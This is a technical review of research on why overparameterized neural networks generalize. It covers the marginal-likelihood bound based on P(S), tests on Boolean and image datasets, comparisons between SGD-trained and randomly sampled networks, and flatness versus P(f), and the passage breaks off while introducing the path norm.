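In one of their replies to the referees, Mingard and colleagues report that a larger σ_w worsened generalization in both ReLU and tanh networks when they trained with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss. The referees did not pursue this. The prior of a ReLU network barely changes with σ_w, so P(S) cannot explain the ReLU result. Mingard and colleagues attribute it to the scale of the last layer's initial weights, which matters more under squared error. Changing σ_w therefore changes both the prior and the starting point of training, so the tanh experiments do not fully isolate the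 prior's effect. The prior probably has the larger effect, because the predictions from P(K) were successful.

With 10^8 draws, the smallest detectable P(S) is 10^(−8), which gives an error bound of about 35% for 64 labels. Direct counting therefore provides little information about harder targets. A seven-input problem also has only 128 possible inputs, too few for a learning curve. Mingard and colleagues chose the targets and so controlled their complexity. In their image experiments, on MNIST and CIFAR10, a larger σ_w again increased the error, but they had to use a rougher complexity measure, based on the density of decision boundaries, and could not calculate the likelihoods.

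### Does simplicity explain generalization?

Sterkenburg and colleagues think that explanations of this kind change the meaning of "simplicity". Classical theorems concern simple classes of functions, whereas recent explanations call individual functions simple, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem linking that kind of simplicity to generalization. In their view, using the same word for both makes a substantive assumption about the data look like an accepted principle of method.

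Mingard and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2023. They point out that the guarantee in *Occam's Razor*, a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues, depends on how many functions a class contains, so a small class of very complicated functions gets the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones. The marginal-likelihood bound also does not depend on how simple the functions are.

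The objection is strongest against the bare claim that networks generalize because P(S) is high, which means little more than that the bias and the data match. The Boolean experiments add testable predictions. One can score a target's complexity without using a network, predict from the score whether networks will learn the target, and predict what happens when their bias weakens. For targets like 1001…, these predictions fail. Why the labels people care about should be simple remains unexplained. Experimenters choose the seven-bit targets and so decide how simple they are, but for photographs the simplicity of the labels is an assumption, though a plausible one.

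There is also a limit on how general a preference for simplicity can be. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, lists the 2025 study among recent work that connects deep learning with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, whose prior comes from random computer programs. He also presents an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam against a universal method. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence that it never learns even though a short rule generates it: always choose a next label to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2.

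The same construction works on a network's prior. Each label then adds at least ln 2 nats to −ln P(S), so P(S) is at most 2^(−m) and the bound is no better than chance. For 128 labels the rule is not short, since describing the network takes more bits than listing the labels. But Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem of scale, because changing the programming language can change it by up to a constant. That constant is negligible for very long strings but can exceed the complexity of a string of 128 labels. At this size no measure of simplicity has a special claim to be the right one, and the case for using the Lempel–Ziv score depends on how well it predicts P(f).

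## Experiments on image datasets, training set sizes and architectures

In a seven-input Boolean problem, the experimenters choose the labels. Image datasets are a fairer test of whether real tasks suit a network's prior, because people labelled the images for other reasons. The datasets also contain enough examples to plot a learning curve. However, every value of P(S) in these tests is an estimate.

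Valle-Pérez and Louis published the largest such study together with their theorem. It contains more than 1,000 experiments on 19 architectures and five datasets.

### Seven requirements

Valle-Pérez and Louis first listed seven things a good theory of generalization should do, in response to two earlier comparisons of generalization measures. In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures, mostly by changing training settings, and reported each one's average performance. In 2020 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues found that a measure can do well on average and still fail badly in particular experiments. Valle-Pérez and Louis did not use a single score, because the right score depends on what it is used for. For example, choosing an architecture requires a correct ranking of architectures, but deciding whether to collect more data requires a correct learning curve.

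The table lists the requirements with their own verdicts on the marginal-likelihood bound.

| Requirement | What the predicted error should do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data difficulty | Rise and fall with the true error when the dataset changes | Met |
| 2. Training set size | Follow the true learning curve | Met |
| 3. Architecture | Reflect differences between architectures, and the weak effect of the number of weights | Met |
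| 4. Optimiser | Reflect differences between training algorithms and settings | Not met |
| 5. Tightness | Be close to the true error, and at least not trivially high | Met |
| 6. Cost | Be efficient to compute | Undecided |
| 7. Rigour | Come with a theorem whose assumptions hold where people apply it | Undecided |

They describe these marks as an aid to the reader, not as formal results. They marked other families of bounds in the same way, but used published results instead of running those bounds on their own data. Their statement that the marginal-likelihood bound does significantly better than the others therefore relies on their reading of the literature, in which they found many gaps. The marginal-likelihood bound also does not do better on every criterion, since bounds based on flatness (how little the loss changes when the weights are perturbed) get a pass for optimisers.

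### Datasets, networks and training

Four of the five datasets contain small greyscale images: MNIST (digits), EMNIST (digits and letters), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The fifth, CIFAR10, contains colour photographs. For binary classification, Valle-Pérez and Louis labelled the first half of the classes 0 and the second half 1.

This produces some odd tasks. In the usual class order, the CIFAR10 task gives aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer one label, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks the other. The network has to separate cats from dogs but not from cars. In EMNIST, a capital O and a lowercase o get different labels, although they can look identical.

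The architectures were a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, plain convolutional networks with 1,024 filters per layer, and 15 standard designs from the VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet families. For most experiments, Valle-Pérez and Louis trained with Adam on batches of 32 or 256 examples and stopped once the network got every training label right. They drew the initial weights from the distribution that defined the prior, and measured the error on each dataset's full test set. Most points are averages over eight runs, each with new initial weights and a new sample of training examples, but some of the largest training sets had only one run.

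They published the results as graphs, without tables of values. The study is therefore better evidence about orderings and slopes than about exact sizes.

### Harder labels and harder images

Valle-Pérez and Louis took 10,000 training examples from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 and corrupted a growing share of the labels. They used the fully connected network and a four-layer convolutional network. For both networks, the bound and the test error rose with the share of corrupted labels. The bound also ranked the datasets correctly, with MNIST lowest and CIFAR10 highest.

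Part of this result is to be expected under any prior, because a random labeling has an average probability of 2^(−m), which makes the bound for completely random labels almost certain to be about 50% or more. The bound for uncorrupted labels is the informative one, because a prior that did not suit images would give a bound near 50% there too.

Zhang and Louis later found the same rise and the same order of datasets with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. They also ran a more revealing test by rearranging the pixels of MNIST images. The table gives their results for 10,000 training examples. Each range of test errors covers four ways of training the network.

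| Images | Fully connected: bound | Fully connected: test error | ResNet-50: bound | ResNet-50: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 3.1–3.4% | 10.1% | 1.4–2.5% |
| Same rearrangement for every image | 14.2% | 3.2–3.4% | 17.0% | 4.1–6.0% |
| Independent random rearrangements | 53.2% | 48.8–49.8% | 50.4% | 43.7–46.0% |

Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, because its kernel depends on the images only through sums over pixels, such as x·x′, and these do not change when the pixels are reordered. The bound therefore had to stay at 14.2%, so this half of the test was almost certain to succeed.

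ResNet-50 combines neighbouring pixels, and the rearrangement changes which pixels are neighbours. Its bound rose from 10.1% to 17.0%, as ln(1/P(S)) rose from about 1,050 to about 1,850, even though the labels were the same and the images still contained all their information. The ranking of the two architectures also reversed, both by bound and by test error. Neither a count of weights nor a score for the difficulty of the labels alone could produce that reversal. The reversal is the most direct evidence on images that P(S) measures how well a prior matches a dataset.

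Rearranging the pixels, as in the last row, removes nearly everything the network could learn. P(S) depends only on the training set, so the jump in the fully connected network's bound implies that each training image got its own rearrangement. The bound, 53.2%, is above 50% because the prior gave these labels a lower probability than a uniform prior would. ResNet-50 still did slightly better than guessing, perhaps because rearranging pixels does not change how much ink a digit contains.

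### Learning curves and their exponents

On logarithmic axes, a learning curve that follows a power law is a straight line with slope −α. Valle-Pérez and Louis plotted test error and the bound on these axes for many combinations of architecture and dataset. The two lines usually had similar slopes, with a vertical gap that depended on the architecture. For the fully connected network trained on EMNIST with batches of 256, the bound also reproduced an unusually steep fall in error between about 4,000 and 15,000 examples. For other architectures, it generally matched only the overall slope.

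They estimated the exponent from the bound in two ways and compared each estimate with the slope of the measured errors. First, they fitted a straight line to the log of the bound against log m. Second, they used the formula α = 1 − 1/r, where r is the ratio of the bound to the error.

Both estimates correlated well with the measured exponents across datasets. The absolute values of the fitted slopes were wrong, which Valle-Pérez and Louis attribute mainly to the systematic error of expectation propagation. They also warn that an exponent's value can depend on how one measures it, so the correlation may be more informative than the absolute values.

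They suggest that the ratio method could help people search for good architectures, because it gives relative exponents from a single training set. In 2019, Benedetto Buratti and Eli Upfal had estimated exponents by training a network on several small sets and fitting a curve. The ratio method doesn't need several sets, but the ratio includes the test error, so the method can't predict the exponent from the training data alone. The result also depends on the training procedure. For ResNet-50 on the original MNIST images, Zhang and Louis's figures give ratios from 4.0 to 7.2, and therefore exponents from 0.75 to 0.86, although the bound is 10.1% in every case.

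The measured exponents clustered by dataset and were smaller for more complex data. There are 95 combinations of architecture and dataset, but if most of the variation is between datasets, the correlation depends largely on differences among just five datasets. Any measure that ranked those datasets correctly would show much of the same correlation, even if it could not distinguish between architectures.

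On MNIST and KMNIST, the fully connected network had an exponent well away from those of the other architectures, and the exponent of its bound also differed from the rest. Valle-Pérez and Louis have no explanation for the difference, but it is good evidence for P(S) because only the architecture changed within each dataset.

With batches of 32, the learning curve for CIFAR10 did not follow a clear power law, though Valle-Pérez and Louis still included its fitted exponents in their comparison. With batches of 256, the curve was closer to a power law and agreed better with the bound. The bound does not depend on batch size, so the better agreement came entirely from a change in the trained networks.

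These curves show only how the amount of data limits performance. The theory assumes infinitely large networks trained to zero error, whereas Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) studied how performance also depends on the number of weights and the length of training. Tom Henighan and colleagues argued later that year that, beyond a certain computing budget, the data-limited curve determines the lowest achievable error. If they are right, the exponents that P(S) tracks matter most as computing budgets grow, but a practitioner with a fixed budget may have an error far above that minimum.

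### Differences between architectures

Changing the architecture while keeping the data fixed is a harder test, because good architectures have similar errors. Valle-Pérez and Louis first varied one feature of a convolutional network at a time, training with plain SGD (batch size 32) instead of Adam.

One such feature is pooling, which replaces the values at neighbouring positions in an image with their average or maximum. On 1,000 KMNIST images, the network with average pooling had the lowest error, followed by the one with maximum pooling and then the one with none. The bound ranked the three networks in the same order, though a random ranking would also be right one time in six. In another experiment, on 10,000 MNIST images, the bound closely followed the changes in error as the number of layers varied.

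The main comparison uses training sets of 15,000 examples. For each dataset, Valle-Pérez and Louis plotted the test error of the standard architectures against the bound and found a clear correlation. But the differences in error were small, and they could not tell what caused the remaining disagreements between the bound and the error. SGD may not sample networks in proportion to the prior, or the estimates of P(S) may be slightly wrong.

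The gap between bound and error also makes architectures harder to compare. Suppose two architectures have errors of 10% and 11%, and their bounds are 1.5 and 1.3 times these errors. The bounds are then 15.0% and 14.3%, so the architecture with the higher error has the lower bound. Such a difference in ratios hardly affects a comparison between MNIST and CIFAR10, where the errors are much further apart, but it can change which of two ResNets has the lower bound.

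The main plots leave out the fully connected and plain convolutional networks, which appear in an appendix, because their extreme values would hide the finer differences between the others. Valle-Pérez and Louis acknowledge that these networks tend to have large errors, which the bound sometimes captures poorly. This weakens the verdict of "met" for architecture, since the bound is least reliable for some of the networks that differ most from the rest. The correlation also disappears below a training set size that depends on the dataset.

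The third requirement is that a theory explain why adding weights to an already large network changes its error so little. The bound has the same value for every width because it is calculated in the infinite-width limit. It agrees with the observation that width matters little, but only because the calculation assumes this, and it cannot capture any effect that width does have. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that the theorem itself has no such restriction and could reflect width if someone computed P(S) for finite networks.

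### Tightness and the remaining requirements

This bound is always below 100%, so the fifth requirement is a real test only if we measure how close the bound is to the error. On the original MNIST images, the bound in Zhang and Louis's figures is more than four times the error for the fully connected network and four to seven times the error for ResNet-50. On the independently rearranged images, it is within about 15% of the error. This fits the power-law analysis, in which the bound is looser relative to the error when the learning curve is steep.

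A bound of 10% for an error of 2% is good by the standards of the field, since many earlier bounds for networks of this kind exceeded 100%. But it is a poor estimate of the error compared with one from a test set. If the network mislabels 20 of 1,000 held-out examples, the true error is below about 3.3% with 99% confidence. The marginal-likelihood bound is useful because it requires neither a test set nor a trained network, so it shows how much of the error one can anticipate from the architecture and the training data.

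Valle-Pérez and Louis did not decide whether their bound meets the criteria for computational efficiency and rigour, because it requires heavy computation and the theorem's assumptions differ from practice. But they judged that it fails the criterion on optimisers. They argue that different versions of SGD perform similarly to a first approximation, so a theory can explain why networks generalize at all without explaining the smaller gains from tuning. They suggest combining P(S) with a flatness measure to capture those gains.

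### Tests by other groups and on more classes

The 2020 study and the later experiments with ResNet-50 share a co-author, Louis, and three datasets. Their agreement gives some confidence in the calculations but adds little evidence about other kinds of data. All of these tests use small images and two labels, and none of the 19 architectures is a transformer, the design behind current language models.

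*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021), which comes from outside the group, tests the same idea. It replaces expectation propagation with a formula that gives an upper limit on ln(1/P(S)) for infinitely wide networks. This is more rigorous, because overestimating ln(1/P(S)) can only loosen the bound. In experiments with wide two-label classifiers, the resulting bound was non-vacuous and correlated with the errors of finite networks. This supports the earlier findings of Valle Pérez and colleagues but does not extend them to more classes or to narrow networks.

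Some independent work uses more classes but measures something other than P(S). In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov trained a residual network on CIFAR10 with different shares of random labels. They estimated the marginal likelihood with a Laplace approximation that treats the weights as independent. Like the Laplace estimates of Lotfi and colleagues, this estimate can differ greatly from P(S). They also tested Gaussian processes, but with a general-purpose kernel that does not come from a neural network.

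Zhang and Louis suggest extending the bound to several classes by standard reductions, such as training one binary classifier per class to separate it from the rest. With ten classes, the combined answer is right whenever all ten classifiers are right, so the combined error is at most the sum of their separate errors. Ten bounds of 5% would give a limit of 50%, which is well below the 90% error of random guessing but probably too loose to distinguish one good architecture from another. A direct estimate of P(S) for ten classes would avoid the sum, but it would require the harder calculation that Valle-Pérez and Louis merged the classes to avoid.

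## Comparing trained networks with randomly drawn ones

Applying the marginal-likelihood bound to trained networks requires evidence that training reaches each function about as often as posterior sampling does. One test is to train the same network many times and count how often it ends up computing each function. Another is to find networks that fit the data without using the gradients that SGD uses to adjust the weights, and see whether they generalize as well as networks trained with SGD.

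### How often training reaches each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate even MNIST digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from new random weights each time and stopping once the network got every training label right. They treated two runs as reaching the same function if the trained networks gave the same labels to all images in a set of 100 test images. For comparison, they drew a million functions from the posterior of the network's Gaussian-process limit. They trained with squared error to avoid expectation propagation (EP).

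The trained networks had an average test error of 1.88%, and the posterior draws averaged 1.61%. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images, yet a few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample. Their frequencies in the two samples usually differed by less than a factor of ten.

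A factor of ten matters little to the bound, because correcting for it would add only ln 10, or 2.3, to the numerator. But the experiment does not rule out a larger factor, because about one run in 43 ended in a function that none of the million posterior draws produced.

The agreement is also less detailed than a match on 913 functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so one can estimate a function's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its labels on individual images. Training and posterior sampling would therefore match on hundreds of functions if they merely had similar error rates on each of a few ambiguous digits.

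Results were similar for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a recurrent network (one that processes text in sequence) that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and a small non-image dataset about the ionosphere. Each result was based on at least 10,000 training runs. The match was looser when Mingard and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, possibly because this required them to estimate the posterior with EP. Adding max pooling to a convolutional network raised the probability of the lowest-error function both in training and in the posterior.

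The posterior even predicted SGD better than the neural tangent kernel did, which is an idealized model of gradient descent in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps. The functions that appeared in ten million draws from this model accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

Trained networks no longer matched the posterior draws well when the training labels were noisy. After Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the labels, trained networks had an average test error of 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for posterior draws. The functions that appeared in both samples still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs.

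Mingard and colleagues explain both the match and its failure by the sizes of the regions that different functions occupy in weight space. If some functions occupy regions many orders of magnitude larger than others, training from a random start will probably reach them more often, whatever the details of the optimiser. Noisy labels make the sizes less unequal, so the optimiser's details matter more. They support this heuristic argument with an analogy to evolution, which tends to find the structures that random sampling produces most often. The argument also fits their observation that the match became tighter as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

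All of these comparisons except the one with noisy labels use fairly easy tasks, with average errors below 6%. Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed, and functions with high error are too rare to count. The evidence is therefore strongest for the functions that training finds most often on clean, easy data.

### Why networks generalize, and why some generalize better

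Mingard and colleagues distinguish two questions that people often mix up when discussing SGD. The first is why networks generalize at all, given that they could fit the training set with functions that do badly on new data. The second is how to improve a network that already generalizes by changing its architecture or training settings.

With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the MNIST network had an average error of 1.13% when trained on batches of 32 images and 2.67% on batches of 512. Raising the learning rate fourfold for the larger batches reduced their error to 2.14%. P(S) was the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain why the errors differ, though it can help explain why they are all so far below the 50% expected from a random choice among the functions that fit the training data. With squared-error loss, larger batches did better.

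P(S) can still help with improvements that come from the architecture, such as max pooling, because these change the prior. The claim that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias concerns the drop in error from 50% to around 2%. Someone choosing between a 1% and a 3% error could accept that claim and still care mostly about the optimiser.

### Searching at random instead of training

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradients, using Guess and Check as well as Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time. With few training examples, both methods found networks with test accuracy comparable to that of SGD-trained networks. Their conclusion, now known as the volume hypothesis, was that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy much more volume than those that do not. In the slides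 for a 2023 conference talk, they acknowledge that the experiments are small and that only Guess and Check depends on volume alone. The other gradient-free methods might share some of gradient descent's biases.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the similarity to how Chiang and colleagues had initialized SGD. They used each method to collect 2,000 versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, that fit 16 MNIST images of 0s and 7s. When the initial weights were uniform between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With the smaller initial weights that are standard in practice, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of Guess and Check hardly changed.

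Large initial weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies the training images correctly, the cross-entropy loss is close to zero, the gradients are tiny and SGD almost stops. With smaller initial weights, SGD keeps moving the decision boundary away from the training images.

Rescaling these ReLU networks does not change the labels they predict, so it affects neither Guess and Check nor P(S). However, changing the starting scale reduced the error of SGD from 16.4% to 3.7%. At this training set size, the starting scale therefore affected SGD's error more than anything P(S) could measure.

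Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted the training set, but further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. The final networks were about as good as those trained from an ordinary random start.

Part of the disagreement with Mingard and colleagues may come from how long each group trained. Mingard and colleagues usually stopped at zero training error, while Peleg and Hein always trained for 60 epochs (passes through the training set). But training length cannot explain all of the disagreement, because SGD networks stopped after a single epoch still did better than Guess and Check networks with a similar normalized loss. Mingard and colleagues also still found a match with the posterior after training for another 64 epochs with Adagrad, a variant of SGD.

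### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, using up to 32 training images from MNIST and up to 24 from CIFAR10. They tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network. For every setting, they used each method to collect 100 networks that fit the training images, and they repeated the experiment with four training sets.

Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD, but the accuracy of Guess and Check stayed about the same as width increased, apart from a slight improvement for narrow LeNets on CIFAR10. P(S), estimated directly from the share of random networks that fit the training data, also stayed constant. Valle-Pérez and Louis had suggested that the bound could reflect the effect of width if P(S) were calculated for finite networks. The bound could not have done so in these experiments, because the benefit of width came from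 the optimizer.

This result also weakens Peleg and Hein's objection to Mingard and colleagues, that the comparison with the Gaussian-process limit does not apply to practical networks because they have finite width. If width hardly affects random networks, an infinitely wide network may be a reasonable substitute for a finite one when sampling from the posterior. The small effect of width has been measured only with very small training sets, so the objection still stands for larger ones.

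As depth increased, Guess and Check became less accurate, SGD's accuracy fell or stayed the same, and P(S) fell. Here P(S) correctly indicated that the deeper architectures suited the data less well. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better with more data.

Chiang and colleagues reported that random networks become more accurate as width increases. They compared networks with similar training loss, after dividing each network's output by the product of its layers' norms (the norm of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Peleg and Hein reproduced the improvement but showed that it depends on this normalization. When they instead divided by the largest gradient of the output with respect to the input, random networks with similar loss became less accurate as width increased. Averaging accuracy over all networks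 that fit the training data avoids the choice of normalization, and this average is also the expected accuracy of a network drawn from the posterior.

### When random networks must generalize

Theorists have asked when a network chosen at random from those that fit the training data is likely to generalize. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) assume that a narrow "teacher" network produces the labels. The learner is a larger network whose weights each take one of q values. Its weights are drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit the training set.

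The proof counts the ways in which a large network can contain the small one. Suppose the teacher has w units per layer, and the learner has D layers of W units. The learner computes the teacher's function if w units in each layer copy the teacher and ignore the rest. This fixes about wW weights per layer and leaves the others free. Random weights meet these conditions with probability of about q^(−wWD), so, approximately,

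ln(1/P(S)) ≤ wWD ln q.

With w = 10, W = 1,000, D = 5 and q = 16, the right side is about 139,000 nats, so the error bound becomes better than guessing after about 200,000 examples. Specifying every weight in the learner would take about 13.9 million nats and require 20 million examples. The narrow teacher reduces both figures by a factor of W/w, or 100.

The limit still grows in proportion to the learner's width, but Peleg and Hein found that P(S) hardly changed with width. The two results are compatible because the proof counts only one way of computing the teacher's function, so P(S) can be much larger than the limit implies.

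If the weights are continuous, the probability of copying the teacher exactly is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve this problem by allowing the copied weights to vary slightly, as long as every output stays within a tolerance τ of the correct value. Small changes can grow as they pass through the layers, so a deeper teacher generally leaves less room for variation. For a teacher with d layers, the probability that a random fitting network misses a new target by more than τ is at most of order

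wdWD/m,

ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of inputs and outputs. The extra factor d is the price of continuous weights, though some deep teachers are stable enough to avoid most of it.

Madhow and Wang also allow wrong labels in the training set. Their proof enlarges the teacher with units that reproduce each wrong label in a tiny region around its example. The enlarged teacher fits all the data and is still correct almost everywhere else. If a share r of the labels is wrong, the error of suitably deep networks of width W is at most of order Wr. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

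These theorems show that a learner can generalize without an optimizer if a small network nearly reproduces the true labels. Like the argument from simplicity, they depend on an assumption about the data.

### Density-of-states sampling

Pakman and colleagues noticed that studies with opposite conclusions had used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein, who found a large advantage for SGD, used at most 32 training examples. In a 2026 study, Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and methods from molecular simulation to measure how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. For many of their models, most networks with low training loss, measured by volume in weight space, performed about as well as those trained with carefully tuned SGD, or better. In one example, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

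Pakman and colleagues used density-of-states sampling to study the range in between. In physics, the density of states is the number of arrangements of a system that have a given energy. Here, *g*(*a*, *t*) is the number of weight settings for which the network predicts *a* training labels and *t* test labels correctly. Each weight is either −1 or 1, so a network with *N* weights has 2^*N* settings.

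Ordinary random sampling would almost never find a setting that fits the training set. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which two physicists published in 2001, uses a random walk that favours rare combinations of a and t:

1. Start with a random network and the same estimate of g for every combination.
2. Propose flipping a few weights, and calculate the new numbers of correct labels, a′ and t′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(a, t)/g(a′, t′), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds one.
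4. Multiply the estimate of g for the walk's current combination by a factor, initially e ≈ 2.718, which discourages the walk from returning there.
5. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and continue. Stop when the factor is very close to one.

Suppose one combination has a billion times as many settings as another. If the estimate of g is correct, the walk is a billion times less likely to visit any given setting in the larger combination than any given setting in the smaller one. It then visits both combinations equally often, so equal visit counts are a sign that the estimated ratios are right.

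Pakman and colleagues applied the method to three convolutional networks with between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, using all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The longest calculation took 645 hours. To limit the computation, they considered only networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a ten-point range. The results therefore give the relative numbers of fitting networks with higher and lower test accuracy, but not P(S), which also requires the number of networks that do not fit.

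The number of networks that fit the training data peaked so sharply at one test accuracy that a network drawn at random from them would almost certainly have close to that accuracy. For the smallest of the three networks, the table compares the test error at this peak with the test error after gradient descent on the full training set.

| Dataset | Training examples | Error, random draw | Error, gradient descent | Difference (points) | Ratio |
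|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 71.5% | 41.3% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 33.4% | 16.8% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 25.0% | 11.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 68.3% | 41.2% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 37.9% | 23.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 32.7% | 23.6% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would reconcile the earlier studies. The difference in error between randomly drawn and trained networks, in percentage points, did shrink between 30 and 300 examples for every network, though in a few cases it widened again at 600. But this difference would shrink even if both errors fell at the same rate. The ratio of the errors is a stricter test, and on MNIST it rose. With small-batch SGD, the ratio for the same MNIST network fell from 1.6 to 1.4, so the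 conclusion depends partly on the optimiser. The close match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 examples fits the proposed trend, but they used two classes, continuous weights and the infinite-width limit.

The studies also disagree about architecture. Doubling the width of the fully connected layer improved the accuracy of random draws in five of six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, but Peleg and Hein found almost no effect. An extra layer helped in three comparisons and hurt in three. Pakman and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular networks and datasets. Restricting the weights to two values also changes the prior, which may partly explain the differences.

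They also doubt that volume is a fundamental explanation. Whether a region of weight space generalizes depends on the true labels, so saying that good solutions fill most of the space nearly restates what it should explain. They attribute the large volume to the network's bias towards simple functions.

### Training with deliberately wrong labels

An optimiser can also find networks that fit the training data but that a draw from the posterior would almost never produce. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a correctly labelled training set S together with an "attack set" of deliberately mislabelled images. The networks learned to fit both sets, but they generalized worse as the attack set grew, even though they still got every label in S right. S had 500 images in the MNIST experiments and 5,000 in the CIFAR10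 experiments, where the task was to separate cars from cats. In both cases, the attack set had at most as many images as S.

P(S) depends only on S and the prior, so the marginal-likelihood bound stayed the same while the test error varied widely. P(S) alone therefore does not determine how well a network that fits S generalizes. The theorem allows a small part of the posterior to have high error, and the wrong labels led the optimiser into that part, so the result is consistent with the theorem.

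The mislabelled images are also training data, but including them when applying the theorem would not give a bound on the error for correctly labelled images, because the attack set comes from a different distribution. The probability of fitting both S and the attack set is much lower than P(S), which shows that the combined labels suit the prior poorly.

Zhang and colleagues used the attack sets to produce networks with a wide range of test errors, then looked for a quantity that predicted those errors. They tried P(f), where f is the trained network's function restricted to the training and test images. Calculating P(f) uses the network's own labels for the test images, so it does not require the true ones. They estimated P(f) with the Gaussian-process limit and found that ln P(f) closely followed test accuracy for both a small fully connected network and ResNet-50.

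Since a fitting function has posterior probability P(f)/P(S), a low P(f) shows that the optimiser found a function that is unusual among randomly drawn networks that fit the training data. P(f) therefore gives information about the trained network that P(S) does not, but one can calculate it only after training. The simple bound based on P(f) also gives a weaker guarantee, because each extra test image can loosen it. Zhang and colleagues know of no tight bound for individual functions.

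The attack sets are also a fairly easy test for P(f). Wrong labels push a network towards irregular functions, and any prior that suits the data assigns such functions a low probability. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the optimiser, neither the test error nor P(f) changed much, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether P(f) can detect the smaller differences between ordinary training methods.

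### Why flatness is an unreliable substitute

Estimating P(f) takes a lot of computation, so researchers often measure flatness instead. A function that occupies a large region of weight space should tend to have flat solutions. Zhang and colleagues measured sharpness, the opposite of flatness, by searching a small box around the trained weights for the largest increase in loss, then dividing that increase by one plus the original loss. For the seven-input Boolean problem, flatness correlated with P(f) among the 1,000 functions that SGD reached most often. On images, flatness correlated with test accuracy much less closely than P(f) did.

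Different weights can compute the same function but differ greatly in flatness. Consider a network with one hidden ReLU unit and two weights, both equal to 1. Changing the first weight to 10 and the second to 0.1 leaves every output the same. But adding 0.01 to the second weight changes the output by 1% before this rescaling and by 10% after it. P(f) is unaffected because it includes all the weights that compute the function. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled a trained MNIST network this way, its sharpness rose steeply and then fell again as training continued.

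Flatness also depends on how long training lasts. The same network reached zero training error after 140 epochs. Between then and the rescaling, the loss kept falling and the solution became flatter, although the function and its P(f) did not change.

For the fully connected networks, the correlation between flatness and test accuracy broke down when plain SGD was replaced with Adam or Entropy-SGD. The correlation between P(f) and test accuracy stayed almost the same. For ResNet-50 trained with Adam, the flatness correlation weakened less. Entropy-SGD explicitly favours flat regions, but networks trained with it generalized only about as well as those trained with plain SGD.

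## Tests that change the optimiser and the training settings

Measures calculated from the trained weights, such as norms, flatness scores and the size of a compressed copy of the network, might distinguish between two training methods, which P(S) cannot do. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and found some promising measures along with surprising failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, made 1.6 million ranking comparisons for 24 measures and found that each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental condition.

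Other work has judged measures by how tight their bounds are. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) showed that no bound can be uniformly tight for networks with far more weights than they need to fit the data.

Zhang and Louis apply a different standard, calling a measure fragile if it changes a lot when the test error stays the same. To test for this, they change one training setting and keep the data and architecture fixed.

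### The path norm

The path norm is a strong candidate for such a test because it is unaffected by the rescaling that distorted flatness scores. To calculate it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all 1s and adds up the outputs. In a ReLU network without biases, this gives the product of the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, summed over all paths. Zhang and Louis divide the sum by the training set size m and take the square root.

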